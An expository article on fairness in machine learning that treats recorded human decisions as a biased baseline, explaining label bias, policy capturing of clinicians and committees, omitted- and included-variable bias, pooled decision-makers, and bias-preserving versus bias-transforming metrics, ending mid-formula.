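# Recorded human decisions as a biased baseline for defining fair ones

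## What it means to treat past decisions as a biased baseline

Employers, banks, courts and universities keep records of their decisions about people, and developers use those records to train and test machine-learning systems. To build a model that assesses loan applications, for example, a developer takes several thousand old files and adjusts the model until its output matches what the loan officers decided. The developer then runs the model on files left out of the training and measures its accuracy as the share of those files on which it agrees with the officer. In both steps, the developer treats the officer's recorded decision, called the label, as the right answer.

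Treating past decisions as a biased baseline means using the information in them without assuming they were correct. Labels on photographs of cats and dogs are mostly reliable, since nearly everyone agrees on them. A loan approval is a judgement, and the officer who made it may have favoured one group of applicants over another. A model trained to match such judgements tends to repeat them, as a British medical school's admissions program did in the 1980s (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*). The records are still useful, because the officers had read the files and presumably wanted the bank's money back, so their decisions contain a good deal of information about who deserved a loan. The analyst models the decisions as the output of a rule that may be unfair, states how a fair rule would differ from it, and asks whether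 the data and assumptions together are enough to recover the fair rule.

Developers seldom have a cleaner record to learn from. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) note that in many domains true labels do not exist or are too expensive to collect. An employer wants the applicant most likely to succeed in the job, but "success" is ambiguous, and employers typically observe it only for the people they hired. Developers therefore use old hiring decisions or evaluators' ratings instead.

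### The decision, the fair decision and the outcome

Datasets often merge the decision a person received with the decision they should have received. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (Zhang, Ying and Miao, 2026) describes a standard loan procedure in which the bank collects an applicant's income, debts and overdue payments, computes a score, and approves the loan if the score passes a threshold. The score leaves out race and sex, as the law requires. Suppose a woman's score passes the threshold but the loan officer refuses her anyway. The bank records the refusal as the observed decision, D, which is 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one, so here D = 0. Under the bank's own standard she should have had the loan, so the fair decision, D*, is 1, although nobody recorded it.

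The third fact is the outcome Y, which is whether the borrower repaid. This applicant has no Y because she never had a loan to repay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with data in which every person receives a loan or bail decision but the outcome is visible only for some. Such outcomes are known as selective labels. One remedy is to train a second model to predict the missing outcomes, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that these predictions will be wrong for some people and can amplify bias, because they are based on incomplete data.

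Even where Y is observed, it differs from D*. A borrower with an excellent file can lose her job a month after getting a loan and default, but the loan was still the right decision given what the bank knew at the time. D* also depends on a standard that somebody has to choose, and it has no definite meaning until that standard is stated. Zhang and colleagues use desert, the idea that people should receive what their actions, efforts or abilities merit. They also allow for a lender who deliberately gives a disadvantaged group extra support, which would change D* for some applicants.

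A few more symbols complete the description.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| D | observed decision | the officer's recorded approval (1) or refusal (0) |
| D* | fair decision, never recorded | the approval or refusal the applicant should have had |
| Y | outcome | repayment or default, seen only for borrowers |
| S | group | 0 for the disadvantaged group, 1 for the advantaged group |
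| X | features | income, debts and other recorded characteristics apart from group |
| Z | auxiliary variable | strength of the file: 0 for weaker, 1 for stronger |

Z is a feature that helps predict the fair decision but does not change how bias distorts that decision. An analyst could reasonably doubt the assumption that file strength behaves this way in a given bank.

Two rules connect these symbols. The observed rule is the probability that D = 1 for a person with given features and group: how likely this bank's officers were to approve someone like her. The fair rule is the probability that D* = 1 given only the features that may legitimately count. (Letters vary in the literature. Zhang and colleagues, for one, write Y for the observed decision and Y* for the fair one.)

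### Ground truth, noise or biased baseline

Treating a record of decisions as ground truth assumes that D equals D* for everybody. Developers then train a model to match the record as closely as possible and take agreement with the record as accuracy. Under this assumption, if officers approved fewer people in one group, fewer people in that group deserved approval. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes this as the assumption of neutrality behind the early decades of such systems, when developers judged success by one number on a fixed test set. Much work on fair machine learning keeps a version of this assumption. Zhang and colleagues observe that most methods still aim to predict the observed decision and add a fairness requirement, such as equal approval rates. The requirement pulls the model away from the labels, so accuracy measured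 against them falls, and fairness and accuracy appear to conflict.

The noise reading is more sceptical. Officers get tired, misread a figure, or decide differently before and after lunch, and so some labels are wrong, but the errors have nothing to do with the applicant's group or the merits of her case. Suppose a random slip reverses one decision in ten. An applicant who had a better than even chance of a fair approval still has a better than even chance of an observed one, so a model with enough data can learn to make the right decisions despite the slips. Measured accuracy falls in a predictable way too. Take a model that matches the fair decision in a share *a* of cases. It agrees with the record when it is right and no slip occurred, or when it is wrong and a slip happened to agree with it:

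accuracy on the record = 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*) = 0.1 + 0.8*a*

A perfect model scores 90%, and a model that is right four times in five scores 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks higher, so a developer can tell which one to use. This case is well studied, since existing research on label errors primarily examines random noise, as Jackson, Groth and Harmouch note in *Fault Lines*.

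Treating past decisions as a biased baseline means assuming that their errors depend on group. Officers may refuse deserving people from the disadvantaged group, approve undeserving people from the advantaged group, or do both. The bias mechanism is the set of probabilities, for each group, that a fair decision turns into a different observed one. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example as a computer program. A neural network estimates whether an applicant can repay. Applicants who can repay get the loan, except that those from a poor neighbourhood face a 21% chance that bias blocks it. Random mistakes then flip some of the decisions in either direction. The same record can therefore contain both noise and bias, and the bias needs its own model.

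Treating past decisions as a biased baseline assumes that the people who made them were trying to be accurate, apart from their bias. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019), an early statement of the idea, posits an unknown, unbiased labelling function and an agent who distorts it but otherwise intends to be accurate. If the agent did not intend to be accurate, the recorded decisions would hardly be worth correcting.

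A model trained to fit past decisions more closely learns the bias in those decisions as well as the applicants' merits. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments in which some of the disadvantaged group's favourable training labels were changed to unfavourable ones. In these experiments, even weak label bias had a sizable effect on the models' fairness, and label bias did more damage than a shortage of data about the group.

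### How a model can score worse and decide better

A better model is guaranteed to score higher on the record under the noise reading, but not under the baseline reading. For example, say that 50 of 100 applicants from the disadvantaged group deserve a loan, and the officers approve 30 of those 50 and refuse everyone else. A model that copies the officers perfectly is 100% accurate on the record and 80% accurate on the fair decisions. A model that approves exactly the 50 deserving applicants is 80% accurate on the record and 100% accurate on the fair decisions. Anyone who chose between them by accuracy on the record, which is the usual test, would pick the wrong one. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that where labels are wrong, misclassifying a person can be the correct thing to do. Giving up fairness for accuracy on such labels therefore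 partly means reproducing past unfairness.

Disagreement with the record is not in itself a good sign. A model that decided each case by coin toss would also disagree with the record, while treating both groups alike. Lower accuracy on D is desirable only when it comes with higher accuracy on D*, and checking this requires cases where something close to D* is known.

Isley and colleagues created such cases artificially. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, and then distorted them by adding an advantage for men. They trained some models on general-purpose numerical summaries of the application documents, which contain traces of an applicant's gender, and others on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. The models trained on the summaries predicted the distorted scores more accurately, but those trained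 only on the criteria were better at predicting the original scores. A developer who had only the distorted scores would therefore have chosen the worse model. The experiment shows that this reversal can happen with realistic applications, though the original scores were themselves human judgements and the researchers decided what form the bias took.

Evidence with real human bias is scarcer, and much of it comes from one dataset. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, started from records of school students and whether they passed an exam. They took the exam result as fair because every student could sit the exam, whereas a rejected job applicant never gets to show what she could have done. They then asked people to predict the students' grades from limited information, and the predictions were biased against boys. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*,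 trained several fairness methods on these predictions for 856 students and tested each method against both the predictions and the exam results. Fairer models were less accurate on the first test but more accurate on the second, and the methods that had looked better on the first did worse on the second. Adriaensen and colleagues used the same source and also found that rival methods wrongly appeared better than theirs when tested against the biased labels. These two results are suggestive rather than conclusive, because they come from one modest dataset and the predictions were made by experimental participants, not professional officers.

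Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, examined which measurements the bias distorts. They chose student datasets with little difference between men and women, assumed these were fair, injected bias, and evaluated every model on both the original and the biased data. Biased labels distorted accuracy and equalised odds, a fairness measure that compares error rates between groups and so relies on the labels to identify errors. Biased labels did not affect the simple difference in favourable predictions between groups, which does not use the labels. Selection bias, where some people are missing from the data, distorted all five measures in the study.

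The models showed no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when tested on the fair version of the data. This agrees with earlier work by Wick and colleagues, which *How to be fair?* (2024) explains theoretically. But the result depends heavily on the choice of datasets. If the groups are alike in the fair data, a method that brings their approval rates closer together will also bring them closer to the fair rates. If the groups differ in ways that legitimately count, the same method could make their rates too similar.

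Correcting the record therefore requires some knowledge of the bias as well as a preference for equality. *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?* (Favier and Calders, 2024) gives an invented example of predicting who will obtain a PhD. Among people who speak two languages, the fair probability is 3% for religious people and 2% for non-religious people. Bias against religion lowers the observed probability for religious people to 1% and leaves it at 2% for non-religious people. A selector who takes everyone with an observed probability of at least 2% chooses the non-religious people and rejects the religious people, which reverses the fair ranking. Lowering the cut-off to 1% for religious people corrects the decision, but the selector has to know who is religious and have some idea of the bias to set that cut-off.

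Favier and Calders also question such corrections because separate cut-offs keep the observed order within each group, which is safe only if bias never changes that order. Their counterexample is a screening model that favours men. Of two male candidates, the one who writes about himself as "he" may beat the one who writes "I", because his sex is easier to detect. The observed order among men would then be wrong too, and no cut-off for men as a group would correct it.

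### Four approval rates

An invented bank supplies a running example. Its applicants are alike in all their recorded features X and differ only in group and in the strength of their files. The bank has so many records that chance variation can be ignored, and its officers approved loans at these rates:

| | Weaker file (Z = 0) | Stronger file (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged group (S = 0) | 18% | 36% |
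| Advantaged group (S = 1) | 37% | 64% |

These four numbers are the observed rule. A stronger file helps in both groups, so the officers evidently paid attention to something relevant. But at the same file strength, the advantaged group does better by 19 percentage points with weaker files and by 28 with stronger ones.

If the table is treated as ground truth, the groups deserve different approval rates. Random errors cannot explain the gaps, because errors that affect both groups equally make their approval rates more alike. If one decision in ten were reversed at random, each recorded gap would be 80% of the fair gap, so the 19-point gap for weaker files would imply a fair gap of nearly 24 points. An analyst who believes that group should make no difference between equally strong files therefore has to look for bias.

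That belief still does not settle what the fair rates are, because different fair rates could lie behind the same recorded decisions. Among the weaker files, the officers approved 18% of disadvantaged applicants and 37% of advantaged ones. The fair rate could be 37% for everyone, in which case the officers refused about half of the disadvantaged applicants who deserved a loan. It could also be 18% for everyone, in which case they approved about 23% of the advantaged applicants who did not deserve one. Or it could be anywhere in between, in which case they made some errors of both kinds.

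Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. The observed rule is identifiable because a bank that collects more files learns its officers' approval rates more exactly. The fair rule is not identifiable so far, since a million more files would confirm the 18% and the 37% more precisely but rule out none of the accounts. Adriaensen and colleagues have the same problem when they try to learn the bias probabilities and the classifier together, because more than one classifier then fits the data equally well and some of those may be biased. They set the probabilities from background knowledge, or estimate them from a small sample that has both biased and unbiased labels.

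Zhang and colleagues instead use the auxiliary variable Z, here file strength, to restrict the form the bias can take. If file strength affects what applicants deserve but not how the bias works, then a single distortion must explain both the 18% and the 36% in one group, and a single distortion must explain both the 37% and the 64% in the other. An explanation that fits the weaker files may fail on the stronger ones. This leaves open what approval rates a fair bank would have had for weaker and stronger files, and how much one would have to assume to find out.

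## Estimating the rule that human decision-makers followed

The invented bank's observed rule fits into four cells because its applicants differ only in group and file strength. Real applicants also differ in features such as income, age and occupation, so most combinations of features turn up once or not at all. The analyst therefore has to fit a model that estimates the rule for these combinations from similar cases. She starts by choosing features that the officers could see when they decided, leaving out anything added to the file afterwards. She then fits a regression or some other classifier that predicts D from those features and group, and tests it on files that she kept out of the fitting. Agreement with the record is the right test at this stage because the aim is only to describe what the officers did, but it would be a poor test of whether a model is fair.

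The last step is to estimate the role of group by comparing the model's predictions for people who have the same features but belong to different groups. A logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no decisions, expresses the difference as a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal. At the bank, the advantaged group's odds of approval are 2.7 times those of the disadvantaged group among weaker files and 3.2 times among stronger ones. A regression with a single term for group would give one number between the two.

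### Models of clinicians and admissions committees

Psychologists call this method policy capturing and developed it long before anyone used it to correct biased records. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) traces it to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, who proposed using linear models to work out how corn judges reached their ratings. Replacing the judge with the fitted model is called judgmental bootstrapping.

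Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested whether such a model could do better than the person it was based on. He used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each judged 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. The clinicians saw only the patients' 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a diagnosis of psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the ratings. He modeled each clinician with a linear regression that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores, and he did not use the diagnoses to fit its 11 weights.

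The clinicians' ratings had an average correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, compared with .31 for the models' predictions. The gain was small, but 86% of the models predicted the diagnoses better than the clinicians they were based on. The share was also 86% when Goldberg built the models on half of the cases and compared them with the clinicians on the other half, and it was still 72% when he built them on a tenth of the cases.

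A model can beat its own source because people are inconsistent. A clinician may rate the same profile differently on two occasions, while the model always gives it the same rating. On the other hand, the model loses any sound judgement that a weighted sum of scores cannot express. Goldberg separated these effects with an equation, given here with simplified letters:

accuracy of the judge = G × E × J + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − J²)

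accuracy of the model = G × E

E is the correlation between the diagnoses and their best linear prediction, which was .46. G is the correlation between that prediction and the clinician's model's prediction, and averaged .68. J is the correlation between the clinician's ratings and the clinician's own model, and averaged .77. C measures whether the clinician's departures from a linear rule were informative, and averaged .08. The model's accuracy is therefore about .68 × .46 = .31. The clinician's departures from the rule reduce this to 77% of its value, or .24, and the information in them adds back a little under .05, which is less than was lost. The total matches the observed .28 apart from rounding.

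Dawes found the same pattern in graduate admissions in 1971. The psychology faculty at the University of Oregon had rated 111 of its graduate students, and Dawes compared these ratings with the admissions committee's earlier ratings of the same students as applicants. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of only .19, although he could calculate this for just 23 students. A linear model of the committee's ratings, built on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college, had a correlation of .25 with the faculty ratings.

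Dawes first explained such results by saying that a model extracts the valid principles behind a person's erratic behaviour. A year later, in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), he wrote "I was wrong." He had asked an assistant to build 10,000 models for each task with weights drawn at random, fixing only whether each cue counted for or against. These did about as well as the models of judges, and sometimes much better. Giving every cue the same weight did better still, as the correlations in his 1979 article show:

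| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values of drawn ellipses, set by a formula | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

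So a model can beat the judge without capturing anything special about the judge. In these tasks, using each cue consistently and in the right direction was enough.

Applying a decision-maker's rule consistently does not remove its bias. Suppose an admissions officer adds five points to every man's score and also makes random errors of up to ten points in either direction. A regression on enough of his scores averages out the random errors but keeps the five points added for men. According to Dawes's 1971 explanation, the model discards a judge's deviations from good principles only if they have no systematic relation to the cues. Favouring one group is a systematic relation, so the model keeps it. Goldberg likewise quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it.

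The results also depend on how the analyst codes the cues. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%, which looked like an exception to the usual pattern. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very uneven distributions, and found that 72% of the models beat their loan officers.

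A model may predict decisions well but be wrong about how people reach them. In *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, Rorer programmed a computer to simulate 11 decision-makers, some of them following rules that members of a real admissions committee said they used. One rule was to reject anyone with a single serious weakness, and another was to add up an applicant's strengths. These rules would lead to different decisions about an applicant with one very poor score and otherwise excellent ones. A linear model nevertheless came close to most of the rules, and its predictions correlated .88 with decisions made by multiplying the cues. Rorer also notes that when cues are correlated, their weights are hard to interpret as the importance a judge attached to each. This matters for fairness because group is usually correlated with other features, so the estimated weight on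 group depends on which of those features the analyst includes.

### Thresholds, flexible classifiers and language models

A regression weight for group is an average over everyone in the data. *Enhancing the Accuracy and Fairness of Human Decision Making* (Valera, Singla and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2018) instead gives every judge a separate threshold for each group. In its model of bail decisions, a judge releases a defendant (D = 1) if the probability that the defendant will reoffend is below the judge's threshold for that group, and otherwise detains them. A judge who is more lenient towards white defendants has a higher threshold for them.

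Each decision narrows down the threshold. Suppose a judge releases Black defendants with risks of 20% and 35% and detains one with a risk of 45%. Her threshold for Black defendants must lie above 35% and no higher than 45%. If she also releases a white defendant with a risk of 50% and detains one with a risk of 60%, her threshold for white defendants lies between those figures, and the model attributes the difference to bias. The method is simple because it assumes that every judge knows the true risk and applies the threshold without error, so all judges predict equally well and differ only in leniency. No threshold would fit a judge who detained one Black defendant at 30% and released another at 40%. Valera and colleagues leave differences in judges' predictive ability to future work.

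Other methods assume less about the form of the rule. Decision trees and neural networks can represent exceptions and combinations that a weighted sum misses, and language models can also use free text, which often contains much of the information about a case. These models have no single weight for group, so the analyst changes the group in each record, runs the model again and counts how often the prediction changes.

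Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, estimated the rule that triage nurses followed when assigning emergency patients a level from 1, the most urgent, to 5. They trained a language model on half of 144,888 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital to predict the nurse's level from the patient's vital signs, history and notes. On the other half, the model's agreement with the nurses was .718, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Published figures for agreement between human experts range from .61 to .81. A conventional classifier that used only word frequencies in the notes reached .50.

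A second language model then reversed the patient's sex in the test records, in both the sex field and the notes. The researchers had already removed cases such as pregnancy, where a reversal would make no sense. Two of them checked 750 of the rewritten records and found no serious changes to the medical facts. The swap changed the predicted level for 8.4% of patients. Most of these changes cancelled out, but the female version of a record was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get a less urgent level. In data from a Boston hospital, the difference was 2.2 points. When the researchers retrained the model on the Boston data without any mention of sex, the average difference between its predictions for men and women almost disappeared, and its agreement with the nurses did not fall.

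These effects are small. In Bordeaux the average shift was about a hundredth of a level, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues consider unlikely to matter for any individual patient. They present the work as a test of the method. Some results suggest that the model reacts to the editing itself. Changing only the sex field altered 32% of the predictions, and changing only the notes moved predictions towards greater urgency whichever sex the patient started with. A record whose sex field contradicts its notes is unlike most of the training records, so these shifts may reflect little of the nurses' behaviour. The full swap avoids this problem and is the more credible test. But the researchers did not repeat the training to measure how much the results vary between runs, and they acknowledge that the model could amplify or distort the nurses' bias.

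A language model can estimate the rule that human decision-makers followed only if it is trained on their recorded decisions. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) also examines gender bias in triage, but it instructs language models to act as experienced triage nurses without training them on such records. Its results show how those models triage patients, not what rule any hospital's nurses followed.

### Information that the record lacks

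Officers and nurses know things that never reach the file. Suppose a university accepts 80% of applicants who have a strong reference letter and 20% of those who do not, whatever their group, and does not record the letters. In the advantaged group 60% of applicants have a strong letter, and in the disadvantaged group 40% do. The acceptance rates are then:

advantaged group: 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%

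disadvantaged group: 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%

Nobody at the university considered group membership, but a regression on the records will estimate that the advantaged group has 1.6 times the odds of acceptance. More data will not remove the gap. Testing on held-out files will not expose the mistake either, because group membership helps predict the decision when it is a proxy for the missing letter.

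Missing information can also hide bias. Suppose 60% of disadvantaged applicants have a strong letter, compared with 40% of advantaged applicants, and the university favours the advantaged group. It accepts 86% of advantaged applicants with a strong letter and 26% of those without, but only 74% and 14% of disadvantaged applicants. The overall acceptance rate is 50% in both groups. Records that omit the letters therefore show no gap, although the acceptance rate for disadvantaged applicants is 12 percentage points lower than for advantaged applicants with equally good letters.

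The same problem affects the triage study. A nurse can hear a patient's voice and see their distress, but the model has only the written record, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues list as a limitation. If men looked sicker than women with identical notes, the model would learn to treat the word "man" as a sign of urgency. Swapping the sex would then change its prediction even if no nurse had considered sex. In the same way, a model trained on the university's first set of records would change its prediction by 12 points when the applicant's group changed. Guerra-Adames and colleagues argue that average differences in how ill men and women are cannot explain their result, because each comparison uses two versions of the same case, but those differences could still have affected what the model learned in training.

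The analyst can at least ask how much missing information it would take to change the conclusion. In *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) do this for police searches, where an officer may respond to a suspicious answer that nobody writes down. They assume there is an unrecorded yes-or-no fact and choose values for how common it is, how strongly it affects the decision to search, and how strongly it predicts that a search would find a weapon. They then recalculate the difference between groups. The values can't be estimated from the data, so the analyst tries a plausible range. Their later version, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, needs only one assumed number, the average gap between a person's true and estimated risk.

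### Controlling for features that bias produced

Analysts who worry about missing information may control for every feature they have. This can make bias disappear from the estimate, a problem that Jung and colleagues, following the legal scholar Ian Ayres, call included-variable bias. In one of their examples, a lender discriminates by refusing mortgages to people from minority neighbourhoods, so an analysis that compares only applicants from the same neighbourhood will find no racial difference. Another example is the American court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), about a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. Comparing only employees with the same education would have hidden the requirement's effect.

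Past bias has sometimes altered the feature itself. If a bank once charged disadvantaged customers higher interest and some of them fell behind as a result, then comparing applicants with the same number of overdue payments hides part of the harm. Similarly, if a nurse takes a woman's chest pain less seriously and describes it as milder in the medical notes, the description already contains the bias. Changing the patient's sex while keeping the description will not reveal it. Guerra-Adames and colleagues accept that sex may have shaped the notes in this way.

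Jung and colleagues' study of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011 shows how much the choice of controls matters. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups as for white people. When the researchers controlled for everything recorded before the frisk, including the place, the suspected crime and the person's behaviour, the ratio fell to about 1.2. But a place or a vague note of suspicious movements can raise the chance of a frisk without doing much to raise the chance of finding a weapon, so the drop doesn't establish that legitimate reasons explain most of the difference.

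To test this, the researchers simulated ten million stops in which the decision to frisk depended on the recorded circumstances but never on race. Among simulated people who were equally likely to carry a weapon, Black pedestrians had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked, and Hispanic pedestrians 1.7 times. A regression with all the controls showed practically no difference between the groups. That result was correct in that the simulated officers did not use race, but it hid the fact that the circumstances they relied on led them to frisk minorities more than the risk of a weapon could justify.

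Jung and colleagues' remedy is to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon from all the recorded information, and then compare frisk rates among people with the same estimated chance. A feature counts only as far as it helps to predict weapons. In the real data, this gave substantially larger racial differences than the regression with all the controls. The method works for frisks because they have one clear purpose and a recorded result, but it is harder to apply where people disagree about what the decision is for. In lending, a postcode may help predict whether an applicant can repay, but it may also reveal a good deal about her race. An analyst needs some view of what may legitimately count before deciding whether to control for it.

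### Pooling decision-makers who differ

Most records combine decisions by many people, and an analyst who fits one model to all of them estimates an average rule that perhaps none of them followed. Suppose a bank has a lenient officer who approves 70% of applicants and a strict one who approves 30%, and neither considers an applicant's group. If the lenient officer handles three quarters of the advantaged applicants and only one quarter of the disadvantaged ones, the bank approves 60% of advantaged applicants and 40% of disadvantaged ones. A model of the pooled decisions would show a 20-point bias that neither officer has. The way the bank assigns cases may still be unfair, but retraining the officers would not fix that.

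Pooling decisions from different people can also hide their individual biases. If one officer approves 60% of the advantaged group and 40% of the disadvantaged group, and a colleague with the same caseload does the reverse, the pooled approval rate is 50% for both groups.

Pooling decisions often helps when the only goal is prediction. Among Goldberg's clinicians, the correlation between ratings and diagnoses ranged from .14 to .39. The average of all 29 ratings for each patient had a correlation of .35 with the diagnoses, compared with .28 for the typical clinician. A linear model of the averaged ratings did slightly worse than the averages themselves, at .33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The averaged ratings were also easier to model, with a correlation of .89 between the ratings and the model's predictions, compared with .77 for individual clinicians'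 ratings. A good fit to pooled decisions may therefore mean only that individual quirks have cancelled out, while any bias the decision-makers share remains.

The triage data illustrate what pooling can conceal. When Guerra-Adames and colleagues separated the Bordeaux cases by the sex of the nurse, almost all of the difference came from patients assessed by female nurses, and the difference for male nurses was close to zero. Female nurses handled nearly four fifths of these cases, so the overall figure of 1.1 points mostly reflects their decisions. The researchers take this as evidence that the model found a real pattern in the records rather than just noise, though they do not claim to know the cause. Male and female nurses may also have seen different kinds of patients.

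Estimating a separate rule for each decision-maker requires a record of who decided each case, which public data often omit. Valera and colleagues tested their threshold model on data about defendants in Broward County, Florida, but the data did not identify the judges, so they invented 60 judges and assigned them thresholds at random. Their experiment therefore shows how the method performs when judges follow thresholds, but not whether real judges do.

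## Defining fair decisions as a correction to observed ones

Estimating the observed rule shows how the officers decided, but an analyst must still specify how a fair rule would differ. Researchers have approached this in at least four ways. Some train a model to predict the recorded decisions subject to a fairness requirement. Others treat the record as fair decisions altered by the smallest distortion that could have produced it. A third group adds a small correction to a model of the decision-maker. A fourth compares the record with another set of decisions without calling either fair. These methods keep different parts of the baseline, so they can give different answers for the same applicants.

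### Predicting the record under a fairness requirement

The usual approach predicts D subject to a condition on how the model treats the groups, and does not model the fair decision D*. Demographic parity, for example, requires the same share of favourable decisions in each group. Conditional demographic parity requires this only among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as file strength. The recorded decisions remain the target, and the model departs from them only as far as the condition requires.

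Suppose the invented bank has equally many applicants from each group, and half of each group has a stronger file. If equally strong files must have the same chance of approval, the model closest to the record approves 27.5% of weaker files and 50% of stronger ones, which are the averages of the two groups' recorded rates. Nobody has argued that 27.5% of the weaker files deserve a loan. If the advantaged group supplied nine tenths of the weaker files, their "fair" approval rate would be about 35%, even though no applicant's merits would have changed.

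Some fairness conditions don't require any departure from the record. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell) calls a fairness metric bias-preserving if a model that reproduces every recorded decision without error is certain to satisfy it, and bias-transforming otherwise. Equalised odds is bias-preserving because it compares error rates between groups, and a perfect copy makes no errors in either group, however unfair the officers were. Demographic parity is bias-transforming because a perfect copy can fail it. A perfect copy of the bank's record, for example, would approve 27% of the disadvantaged group and 50.5% of the advantaged group.

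Wachter and colleagues applied the test to 20 metrics from a 2018 review and counted 13 as bias-preserving, although two of these qualify only where a model can predict perfectly without using group membership. The other seven include both kinds of demographic parity and several causal metrics, such as counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. Mathematicians have proved that several of the bias-preserving metrics generally conflict, but their proofs exclude perfect prediction, and a model that copied the record perfectly would satisfy all of these metrics. A developer who chooses among them is therefore choosing how to distribute a model's errors in copying the record.

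Equalised odds can also be read as a form of conditional parity in which the "chosen respect" is the recorded decision. It requires equal treatment of people whom the officers treated alike. A developer who adopts it accepts, perhaps without noticing, the officers' decisions as a legitimate reason for treating people differently.

### The argument that the status quo is not neutral

Wachter and colleagues illustrate the problem with the grades that students in England received in 2020, when the pandemic prevented exams. The exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that fitted grades to each school's past results. This capped the grades of excellent students at schools where earlier students had done poorly. After a public outcry, officials used teachers' predictions instead. This removed the cap, which Wachter and colleagues call a technical bias, but not the social bias behind it, such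 as unequal access to good teaching and tutoring. Bias-preserving metrics can show whether a model adds technical bias, but their baseline already includes the social bias.

Wachter and colleagues begin their legal argument with the two forms of discrimination that European Union law prohibits. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. They conclude from the law's treatment of indirect discrimination and positive action that it aims at substantive equality, meaning that groups should have equal chances in practice. Formal equality, which means treating like cases alike, is not enough to achieve this if history has put the groups in different circumstances. On this view,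 preserving the pattern of past decisions is a choice, and whoever makes it must justify it.

This could matter in court, where a claimant normally has to show that the contested system disadvantages a protected group. If the system is an accurate model that satisfies a bias-preserving metric, the claimant may only need to show that past decisions in that field disadvantaged the group, because an accurate model will often have reproduced the disparity. The operator must then show that the system serves a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means. That defence may fail if a less harmful means was available, and Wachter and colleagues suggest that a bias-transforming metric could count as one. They do not claim that bias-preserving metrics are illegal. They note that the same argument applies to models trained on past decisions with no fairness condition.

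Bias-preserving metrics are suitable for finding faults in a model and for decisions where the label is known exactly, such as a biopsy result. Bias-transforming metrics can do harm. For example, a lender that enforces demographic parity blindly may give loans to people who cannot repay them because discrimination has kept their wages low, and some of those people may go bankrupt. A developer can also pick a conditioning feature that makes the system look good. The law is unsettled on how far companies must dismantle inequality that they did not cause.

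One reply is that the test describes a metric's relation to the record, not its relation to bias. The university in the earlier example accepted 50% of each group but favoured advantaged applicants by 12 percentage points over others with equally good reference letters. A perfect copy of that record satisfies demographic parity, a bias-transforming metric, yet keeps all of the bias. Equalised odds would expose the bias if the developer measured errors against the decisions of a trusted panel instead of the university's own. So the choice of labels can matter more than the choice of metric. This reply doesn't defeat the legal argument, since someone who chooses to keep an old pattern can still be asked for reasons. But it means that satisfying a bias-transforming metric is weak evidence that a system is fair.

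### Treating the record as the nearest biased version of fair decisions

In *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, Jiang and Nachum apply the fairness condition to the hidden fair decisions, D*, instead of to the model. They assume that D* satisfies the condition and that the observed decisions, D, do not. They also assume that, of all the rules with the same amount of bias, the observed rule is the closest to the fair rule, on average over all applicants. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

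This assumption leads to a formula for the fair rule. For a person with features x, and a decision d that is either 1 or 0:

P(D* = d | x) ∝ P(D = d | x) × exp(λ₁c₁(x, d) + … + λ_K c_K(x, d))

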